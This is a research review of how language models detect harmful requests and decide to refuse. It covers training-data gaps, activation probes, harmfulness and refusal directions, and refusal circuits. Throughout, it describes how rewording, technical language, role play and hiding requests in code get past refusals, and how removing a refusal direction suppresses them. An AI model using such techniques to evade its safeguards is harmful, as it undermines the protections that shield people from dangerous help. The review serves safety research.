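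Some researchers have added technical material to safety training data. For *SAFER* (2025), a team used harmful molecules and proteins from two scientific databases to build about 4,000 training examples on subjects such as chemical synthesis and substance abuse. The team wanted to make models safer in specialised fields, which suggests that it found the public data for those fields insufficient.

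*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that many refusals in public datasets follow the same templates, even where the prompts are diverse. Such stock phrases can encourage shortcuts, so varied prompts may not be enough.

Technical requests could also disappear while developers prepare the data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a process that adds a harmful prompt to the training set only if the prompt produces an acceptable refusal, which leaves a gap in what the model learns. If technical wording makes refusals less likely, as it did in SORRY-Bench, this process should lose more technical prompts than blunt ones, including some of the examples the model most needed. The paper proposes either attaching a general refusal to each failed prompt or trying again while pushing the model more strongly towards refusing.

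OpenAI's training process has a similar filter. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model write demonstration answers and then removed the unsafe ones. A prompt that the filter removed from the demonstrations could still be useful in the later reinforcement learning stage, which doesn't need a ready-made refusal because it scores whatever answer the model gives.

### Do private training sets have the same gaps?

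Golchin and Wetter think companies' private training data and internal tests probably rely on similar trigger words. They designed their rewriting method using only public datasets, yet it worked on models from many developers, who had found those models reasonably safe in internal tests.

This is weak evidence about what the private data contains, because shortcut learning or competing objectives could produce the same result even if the training had included similar requests. The only OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about OpenAI's recent training.

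Researchers sometimes use public safety benchmarks as training data, so any gaps in the benchmarks could carry over into training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) built its safety training set from 180 SORRY-Bench requests and 220 HEx-PHI requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) used 1,844 harmful prompts from sources that included AdvBench, and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

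Collecting more public data may add less variety than its size suggests. *STAR-1* (2025) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, but only 40,961 unique ones remained after refinement, less than 8% of the total. The sources were all research projects, but a large company can also draw on its own users' conversations and commission new examples.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the data used to train a recent model to handle dangerous biology requests safely. The data includes synthetic examples, examples from real use, and partly synthetic examples based on threat scenarios, which the company chose to cover a broad range of dangerous agents and high-risk workflows. For cybersecurity, the company added simulated tasks that train the model to act safely as well as to give safe answers.

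This makes it unlikely that OpenAI relies only on the blunt requests found in AdvBench. Examples about laboratory workflows probably contain specialist vocabulary, but the description doesn't include their number or wording. A scenario about an advanced technique can still produce a request with an openly stated harmful aim.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's main safety tests use difficult conversations based on real use, because its models had come close to the maximum score on earlier tests. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's internal tests merely repeat the wording of public datasets. However, the company built the new tests around cases where existing models gave poor responses, so they may miss kinds of failure that nobody had noticed.

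OpenAI also uses AI models to write adversarial prompts for training. To check whether the resulting refusals extended to new attacks, it took half the prompts in each of its fixed tests from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. GPT-6 Astra had high refusal rates on these tests, so it had learned more than a list of familiar prompts, but the results don't show the effect of technical wording separately.

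OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.8% for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use prompts, the score rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. The share of harmless prompts answered without over-refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave a less favourable result than OpenAI's internal test. GPT-6 Astra, running with additional safeguards, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. OpenAI's test may be easier because some of its prompts come from the same kinds of source as the training data. The tests also used different measures. OpenAI counted safe responses, while SecureBio counted refusals, and an answer that was not a refusal could still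 carry little risk.

OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to discuss threats from future models and ways to test for them. Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for the company by trying to get around them. But in describing its refusal training data, OpenAI doesn't mention specialists writing or checking the examples.

Professionals contribute to other parts of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law, says that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work to make the model better at assisting with it. The document lists safety as one possible use of synthetic data but gives no separate figures for refusals. If professionals mostly write examples of helpful technical answers, and few refusal examples use the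 same style, a model could learn to treat professional language as a reason to help. The disclosures don't establish whether this happens.

It is also unknown how many of OpenAI's refusal examples use technical language without trigger words, and how many of those have a harmless counterpart in the same style. Researchers auditing public data have counted words, topics and near-duplicates, but have not compared the wording of prompts with the consequences of answering them. They could start with openly documented models such as Olmo 3, labelling each safety prompt for both.

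## Reading harm from a model's internal activity

An audit of safety data can identify shortcuts a model might learn, but not which ones it learned. If a model is openly available, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while processing a request. These numbers might differ between harmful and harmless requests even when both use neutral language. In that case, a model that answers the harmful request had the information it needed to refuse but didn't use it, as competing objectives would predict. If the numbers reflect only wording, the failure happens earlier, before the model computes the effects of answering.

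### Activations, layers and probes

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called activations. It then updates these lists in a series of steps called layers, and each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's list. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. By the later layers, the last token's list can contain information about the whole prompt.

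A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from the activations. To build a probe for harm, researchers run a model on prompts with known labels, harmful or harmless, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels, without changing the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses a common method, logistic regression:

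$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, *b* is a fixed offset, and *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the offset, and converts the total into a probability. For example, if *x* = (2, −1), *w* = (1, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 1 and *p* is about 0.73. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold for flagging a prompt as harmful.

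Researchers test the probe on prompts they left out of training. Besides accuracy, they often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a probe can have a high AUC and still flag too many harmless prompts at its threshold.

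### Why high scores on familiar prompts prove little

Probes often score well on standard tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes of Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper concludes that the model's activations already contain information about safety in a form that a simple linear rule could separate. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a logistic probe of one layer of this model would need only 4,097, so their success is weak evidence that a simple rule would work.

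Even if a logistic probe got the same scores, it would still be unclear what the probe was detecting. Activations contain a lot of information about wording because predicting text requires it. A probe can therefore learn the same wording shortcut as a model, and testing the probe on new prompts from the same dataset won't reveal this.

One check is to train a second classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe does better. Tsatsos did this with the *XSTest* questions, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and tested each probe on types of question it had not seen in training. Across four models, the average AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes and 0.73 for the best text classifier. The probes therefore used information that word and letter patterns didn't easily provide. All four were base models, which had not had instruction tuning, so some information about harm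 seems to be present before refusal training begins.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on unfamiliar prompts. When Tsatsos applied the same kind of probes to OR-Bench, their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

### Probes that respond to sentence patterns

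Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained probes on the last layer of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, each time using one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets.

On unfamiliar datasets, however, the probes missed most harmful requests. The researchers trained them on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. The probes caught between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench requests and between 0% and 31% of HarmBench requests. They did much better on Dolly, a harmless dataset, classifying 79% to 95% of it correctly. Sentence form may explain some of this, because one of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca consists largely of commands.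 A probe could have learned that questions are harmful and commands are harmless, and AdvBench contains only commands.

Wang and colleagues then ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary was therefore enough to separate the datasets, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

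In the second study, the researchers tested the probes on "cleaned" versions of four harmful datasets. They had GPT-4o replace dangerous terms with similar-looking harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy fell from between 98.6% and 100% on the original data to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned versions. For a probe of Gemma 3 4B trained on Dolly and AdvBench, it fell from 100% to 27.5%.

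The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a correct answer, which affects what this drop means. The cleaned datasets were meant to contain only harmless prompts, yet in the second study Wang and colleagues say that a classifier that understood harm should be much less accurate on them. That would make sense only if "accuracy" meant the share of prompts that the probe labelled malicious, and the drop would then be a good result for the probes. But in the third study they say that the probes misclassified harmless prompts as malicious. This fits the rest of the results, so accuracy must be the share labelled harmless. A score of 27.5% therefore means that the probe wrongly labelled 72.5% of the cleaned prompts malicious.

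The third study first had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts so that they kept their harmless meaning but no longer followed the original sentence patterns. Accuracy mostly recovered. The table shows the results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

| Model | Original data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
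| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

In another test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in *XSTest*. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning typical ways of phrasing a request.

The probes kept flagging the cleaned prompts after the dangerous terms had gone, which is strong evidence that sentence patterns matter. The exact percentages are less certain, because Wang and colleagues don't report checking by hand that GPT-4o had made every prompt harmless, and some flagged prompts may still have looked suspicious. The recovery after rewording is less informative than it seems, since the probes tended to label unfamiliar prompts harmless anyway. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm in a new sentence pattern.

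Changing the probe made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the cleaned prompts, at roughly 23% to 30% accuracy. Probes of the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. Even probes of the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar prompts, so detecting harm in these datasets takes almost no understanding of the request.

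The paper criticises probes but doesn't conclude that the models themselves fail to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness. However, a word counter can separate the same kinds of dataset, so a model that relied on trigger words could have done equally well. The researchers don't report asking the models about the cleaned prompts.

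### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar phrasing. For example, adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use and analysing it during an authorised investigation involve much of the same technical vocabulary. Schwarz trained probes of five models on AdvBench and Alpaca. Their AUCs were at least 0.996 on a standard test but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs.

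The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The harmful request still got the higher score in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Two word-based classifiers trained on the same data did considerably worse than the probes, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57.

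For three of the models, Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs and tested them on other pairs. These probes had AUCs of at least 0.98, so better training data made the distinction much easier to detect. But the word-based classifiers also reached about 0.95 when trained on matched pairs. Even carefully matched requests use different words to describe harmful and harmless actions, and a probe can learn those differences.

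*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar benefit in detecting instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads. A standard probe scored almost perfectly in the usual evaluation but raised false alarms on 80% of one set of closely matched harmless cases and 98% of another. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications the probe had seen during training.

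*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger failure, in which removing highly predictive words reduced probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes relied on surface cues. However, a probe that had only lost its information should score about 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means the probe nearly always ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so removing the words must have reversed the pattern it had learned.

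### The probe in CB-Bench

Wu and colleagues used their benchmark CB-Bench to look for information about consequences inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes at every layer on matched requests, which paired an alarming background with a harmful consequence or an innocent background with a harmless one, and tested them on mismatched requests, where the pairings were swapped. A probe that had learned to detect harmful consequences would classify all the mismatched requests correctly, while one that had learned to detect alarming backgrounds would misclassify them all.

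The probes performed poorly in early layers, almost perfectly in middle layers and less well in late layers. The model's behaviour was much less reliable. When the background changed from alarming to innocent, the model answered 61% of the harmful questions it had refused. When the background changed from innocent to alarming, it refused 26% of the harmless questions it had answered. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model internally represents the difference between wording and consequence but doesn't consistently use it when responding.

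The probes may have succeeded simply by recognising questions from their training data. Each CB-Bench question appears word for word in one matched and one mismatched request, so training on the matched requests could have included every question in the test. Wu and colleagues don't report keeping whole groups out of training.

Even if the probes had separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones, this would not have shown that they detected danger, because the two groups also asked for different kinds of information. The generation instructions called for harmless questions about laws, ethics or consequences, and for harmful questions that sought usable, dangerous information. A probe could separate a question about legal penalties from a request for a procedure without representing how dangerous either answer would be. A better comparison would pair each harmful procedure with a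 harmless one in the same style.

The poor results in early layers don't rule out the possibility that the probe only needs familiar words, because the activations at a given position may not yet contain information from the whole question. Accuracy could rise in later layers because the model has combined the words of the question, even if it hasn't worked out the consequence of answering.

The drop in late layers is also hard to interpret. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size was close to zero in early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed strong in late ones. That paper compared harmful and harmless prompts in general, whereas Wu and colleagues tested only mismatched requests. Late layers might carry a strong harm signal but also be more influenced by the user's stated purpose, which would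 make mismatched requests harder for a probe to classify. Running both tests on the same model would help settle this.

### Trigger words with the style held fixed

Methods other than probes can also separate harm from wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared refusals and probe scores for four types of prompt, with 120 of each. Kwon took the harmful prompts from AdvBench and sorted them into two types by whether they contained words from a fixed list of trigger words. The other two types were alarming but harmless prompts from *XSTest* and plainly harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model.

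| Prompt | Refusal rate | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, with trigger words** | 100% | 0.98 |
| **Harmful, without trigger words** | 100% | 0.98 |
| **Harmless but alarming** | 59% | 0.23 |
| **Plainly harmless** | 8% | 0.04 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words, so trigger words couldn't have raised its refusal rate. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Kwon describes this as a small effect of wording, but with about 120 prompts of each type, chance could easily produce a 7-point difference. In both models, harm had a much larger effect on refusal than trigger words did.

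These results seem to conflict with Golchin and Wetter's audit, in which removing trigger words had a large effect. The results probably differ because of how the researchers obtained the prompts. Golchin and Wetter rewrote requests, sometimes changing more than the trigger words. Kwon selected existing prompts that contained none of the listed words, and such prompts can still be blunt commands with openly harmful aims.

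Selecting prompts from one dataset has the advantage of keeping the style nearly the same, but it also means the test concerns individual words and gives no direct evidence about technical register. Because AdvBench is so widely used, the models may also have learned to refuse these requests or very similar ones.

The comparison between the two kinds of harmless prompt is less controlled because they come from different datasets. Kwon notes that the gap between 59% and 8% is an upper bound on the effect of alarming words, since *XSTest* questions differ from Alpaca instructions in other ways. Jordan also measured refusal rates far below 59% on the safe *XSTest* questions in recent commercial models, so wording may have an unusually strong effect on this small model.

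The probe gave alarming but harmless prompts an average score of only 0.23, although the model refused most of them. If the probe was detecting harm, the model had information that these prompts were harmless and refused them anyway, as it would if it relied on wording as a shortcut. But the probe's training data included AdvBench, and its scores depended heavily on familiar phrasing. In a separate check, it gave AdvBench prompts an average of 0.97 and the unsafe *XSTest* questions only 0.49. The alarming but harmless prompts may have scored low partly because they don't resemble AdvBench prompts.

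The probe distinguished the unsafe *XSTest* questions from the safe ones, with average scores of 0.49 and 0.21 and an AUC of 0.79. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, the probe caught more unsafe questions, but the share of safe questions it flagged rose from 12% to 64%. Adding more varied harmful examples can make a probe worse if the harmless examples don't also become more varied.

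### Why the results differ

The studies by Wang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Kwon seem to support different conclusions about whether harm or wording matters more. The table compares them.

| Study | What it controlled | Models | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | Sentence patterns stayed the same after dangerous terms were replaced | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B | Probes flagged most of the harmless prompts | Harmful and harmless training prompts differed in style as well as harm |
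| **Wu and colleagues** | Each question appeared with both an alarming and an innocent background | Qwen2.5-7B | Probes of middle layers were almost perfect | The same questions may have appeared in training and testing |
| **Kwon** | All harmful prompts came from the same dataset | Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B | Refusals changed little without trigger words | The harmful prompts were blunt and probably familiar |

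All three studies include a model from the Qwen2.5 family, so differences between model families are unlikely to explain the results. The probes' training data is a better explanation. A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of prompts it sees. Wang and colleagues' harmful and harmless datasets differed in sentence patterns, which a probe could use as a shortcut. In CB-Bench, both groups consisted of a background sentence followed by a neutral question, so sentence patterns were much less useful and the probe had to rely on something else, such as the type of question. Kwon's main result concerns the model's refusals, which can depend on different information from what a probe finds.

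Probes differ widely in how often they flag the safe questions in *XSTest*. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of them, Kwon's flagged 12%, and those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. But Schwarz's probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. A low rate of false alarms on a familiar set of alarming-sounding questions is therefore poor evidence that a probe can recognise harmless technical work.

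*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on technical vocabulary. It studies probes that monitor conversations about chemical and biological hazards as a model writes its answer. Such probes often raise false alarms when specialist terms appear in harmless discussions, and earlier work found that this continued even when the training data included many harmless specialist conversations. He, Sel and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the way a few high-scoring tokens can determine the verdict on a whole conversation. They trained probes to require support from several parts of the text instead. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the new probes caught considerably more harmful ones.

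The false alarms suggest that specialist vocabulary can raise a probe's harm score for a conversation. In *SORRY-Bench*, by contrast, technical terms made models more likely to comply. The same words can have opposite effects because the probe and the chatbot are trained on different data. A chemical weapons probe is trained on many harmful examples with specialist terms, while a chatbot's refusal training may contain few.

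None of these studies compares plain and technical versions of the same harmful request. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) comes closer. It trains probes on openly harmful prompts and tests them on 100 disguised ones that contain no trigger words from the training set. But the disguises include film scripts and educational role play as well as debugging code, so an overall score would not isolate the effect of technical language.

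A direct test would use harmful tasks and similar harmless ones, each written in both plain and technical language. Researchers could train a probe on the plain versions of some tasks, test it on the technical versions of others, and compare it with a classifier given only the text. They would also need to record which requests the model refused. If the probe detected harm in technical requests that the model answered, the information about harm would have carried over, so mismatched generalisation would have to involve the link between harm and refusal. If the probe failed, the model might still represent the harm differently, so researchers would need to check by training another probe on technical requests.

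Even a perfect probe would show only that the model's activations contain information about harm. That information might not affect the model's answer. Testing whether refusal depends on it requires changing the activations, for instance along a harmfulness direction that is separate from the refusal direction.

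## Changing internal activity to see what refusal depends on

To test whether a model's refusals depend on the harm signal that probes detect, researchers change its activations as it processes a request and check whether its answer changes. If strengthening the signal makes a model refuse to explain how to bake a cake, the signal must influence refusal.

A model might answer a harmful request in technical language because the wording hides the harm and the request looks like ordinary work. It might also recognise the harm and answer anyway. The answers could look identical, but the first problem requires teaching the model to recognise harm in technical prose, and the second requires teaching it to refuse once it has recognised the harm.

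### Directions and steering

Researchers often represent a property such as harmfulness as a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the property varies. The usual way to find one is to calculate a difference of means, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *HARC*:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here *D*⁺ is a set of prompts with the property, *D*⁻ is a set without it, and *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x* at a chosen layer and token. Researchers average *h*(*x*) over each set, subtract the *D*⁻ average from the *D*⁺ average, and scale the result to length 1. For example, if harmful prompts average (3, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0) and the direction is (1, 0).

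Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations as the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With α = 2, a harmless prompt at (1, 2) moves to (3, 2), where the harmful prompts usually are, although its text hasn't changed. In a related method, activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt's run into another's.

The difference of means captures every difference between the two sets of prompts, including style, so a direction can contain the same shortcuts as a probe. A strong push can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to harm, so careful experiments include a push of the same size in a random direction for comparison.

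### One direction for refusal

In 2024, refusal appeared to depend on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this direction by calculating the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it greatly reduced refusals on a set of 100 harmful ones. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

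The experiment showed that the direction influenced refusal but did not establish what it represented. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of instructions differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model was about to refuse. The direction could have represented harmfulness, the upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

### Separating harm from refusal

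Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. To distinguish harm from refusal, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few tokens that the chat template adds after the instruction. They chose these positions because they had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often without the added tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form there.

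The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, in which they answered harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, whether or not the model had refused it. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. These instructions were not disguised, so a model can recognise harm and fail to act on it even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

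Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping doesn't rule out another explanation. The activations at the end of the input might still represent harm, and the model might have misjudged these instructions. To test this, they calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the input. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions represented different things.

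Zhao and colleagues then changed the task so that a model that detected harm had to reply with a word of agreement instead of refusal. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the pattern, which they illustrate with two examples.

| Instruction | Without steering | After changing the harmfulness signal | After adding the refusal direction |
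|---|---|---|---|
| **Making a cake** | "No" | "Certainly" (signal increased) | "No" |
| **A plainly harmful task** | "Certainly" | "No" (signal reduced) | "No" |

Changing the harmfulness signal reversed the model's judgement in both cases. Adding the refusal direction to the harmful task made the model reply that the task could *not* cause harm. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to answer "Certainly", meaning that the task could cause harm. The simpler explanation is that the refusal direction makes words associated with refusal more likely, even when they are the wrong answer.

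However, replying "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The test shows that the two directions do different things, but the refusal direction may still represent little more than the negative words models use when they decline, rather than a decision to decline.

The harm signal also remained in some requests that had got past refusal. Zhao and colleagues used it to build Latent Guard, a classifier that checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of known harmful or harmless instructions. They report that Latent Guard classified 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had succeeded against Qwen2 as harmful, compared with 17.8% for the separate guard model Llama Guard 3. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions also left the harm signal largely unchanged.

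The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence than the steering test. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Kwon found a similarly low value in a small model and at first concluded that refusal relied on a separate feature from harm. Kwon later withdrew that conclusion because over-refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had made the two directions look more different than they were. The similarity also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that it peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers.

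Some of the harm signal appears to form before refusal training. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* describes steering a finished chat model with directions taken from earlier stages of its training. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, while directions from any stage of post-training worked much better. This is consistent with pretraining teaching a model something about harm and post-training strengthening the link between that knowledge and behaviour. The later directions could also work better because they come from versions more similar to the finished model.

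### Whether refusal has more than one direction

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) challenged the 2024 account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* by studying a wider range of refusals. Their 11 categories included hate speech and help with crime, but also incomplete questions, requests beyond a model's abilities and over-refusals. They calculated a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

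In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Most pairs were therefore related but distinct, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near 0. Safety refusals were more like each other than like refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

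Despite these differences, steering along each direction had much the same effect. The test set had 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, selected so that the unsteered model handled half of each group correctly. After steering, Gemma 2 refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. The refusals varied more in style than in number. One direction led the model to emphasise that it wasn't human, while others led it to cite danger or the law.

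Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control over how often a model refuses. But the steering was so strong that Gemma 2 refused almost everything, which left little room for differences between directions to appear. Removing directions revealed more differences. Models usually kept most of their refusals after losing a direction based on one category, but removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 categories had a broad effect. A further analysis broke the activations into simpler features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to certain styles and subjects.

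This helps to reconcile the competing accounts, since one direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses even if the model normally uses several. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion, finding families of directions that could control refusal. These results are compatible with the distinction between harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues were mostly comparing varieties of refusal, because they measured activations after the end of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found mainly refusal.

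A more radical objection is that the refusal direction reflects whether a sentence is a command, rather than whether its subject is harmful. A forum analysis tested this with 20 sets of four sentences, which put a harmful and a harmless subject each into a command and a statement. Across nine models, switching between command and statement changed the author's measure about eight times as much as switching between harmful and harmless subjects.

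This is weak evidence about refusal in current chatbots. The models ranged from 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and some weren't trained as assistants. The author also devised the measure, basing it on pairs of stock replies such as "I can't" and "Of course" rather than on harmful and harmless requests. A direction that separates two kinds of reply may not be the one that affects how a model judges a request. A model also has less reason to refuse a statement, since a statement doesn't ask for anything. Still, the analysis reinforces the warning from probe studies that sentence form can be mistaken for harm.

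There is also evidence that a refusal direction can still work after a large change in wording. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that directions calculated in one language worked in others. Plain and technical English may share a direction too, but a technical request might still activate it too weakly to cause a refusal.

### What a refusal circuit would require

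A direction describes a signal but not the parts of the model that produce it. Some researchers go further and describe a refusal "circuit". To justify that word, they would need to identify specific components and show that each affects the next and that together they account for most of the model's refusals. The circuit should also account for refusals of requests unlike those the researchers used to find it.

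In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for a refusal circuit in six models. They compared pairs of prompts that differed by a harmful word, and searched for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focused on that word. They also identified later heads that pushed the model towards refusal, and neurons that strengthened the push. Disabling either the heads that focused on the harmful word or the neurons weakened the later heads' contribution to refusal much more than disabling random components did.

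The researchers then swapped only the detection heads' output between the paired prompts. In five models, replacing the harmful prompt's output with the harmless prompt's removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity. The reverse swap produced 39% to 71% of the difference. In Llama 3, the effects were only 0.7% and 18%, so that model seems to rely more on other routes.

These detection heads may be trigger-word detectors, because the method selects them for reacting to a harmful word. It wasn't designed to find components that detect danger from a combination of neutral terms. Such components may exist, but finding them would require a technical request without trigger words.

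In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a similar sequence in three models, using both politically sensitive and harmful requests. In each, one attention head acted as a "gate" that affected later "amplifier" heads. Switching off the gates weakened 10 of the 14 later heads tested across the three models. But replacing a gate's activity with that from a matched harmless prompt closed only 1% to 8% of the measured gap between sensitive and harmless prompts. In a small test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 prompts even with its gate switched off. Frank describes the gate as a trigger within a larger refusal process.

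Attention heads may not be the main components of refusal circuits in every model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal circuits across post-training methods, allows that some may depend mostly on the blocks that process each token separately. Researchers have found components that influence refusal and some of the connections between them, but not yet a complete circuit that explains when a model refuses.

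### Harm missed or harm ignored

Different disguises seem to interfere with different signals. Chua and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B's harm and refusal signals on requests it had failed to refuse, both before it began its answer and while it was writing. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Disguise | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
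|---|---|---|---|
| **Role play** | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| **Rewriting the request** | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| **Hiding the request in code** | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Role play is the clearest case of a model that recognises harm but doesn't act on it. Requests hidden in code looked much like harmless prompts before the answer began, so the model had apparently missed the harm. When signs of harm appeared later, the model may have recognised it only then, because it processes its own words as it writes and a harmful answer can be more explicit than the request.

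The rewritten requests are harder to explain. Chua and colleagues argue that disguises work by suppressing one signal or both, but here the refusal signal was present and the model still answered. The refusal direction may not be enough to produce a refusal, or it may reflect something other than refusal. The analysis covers only one method of each kind, and it measures the signals without changing them. The researchers' training method, which links the two signals, is a more direct test of whether the gap between them matters.

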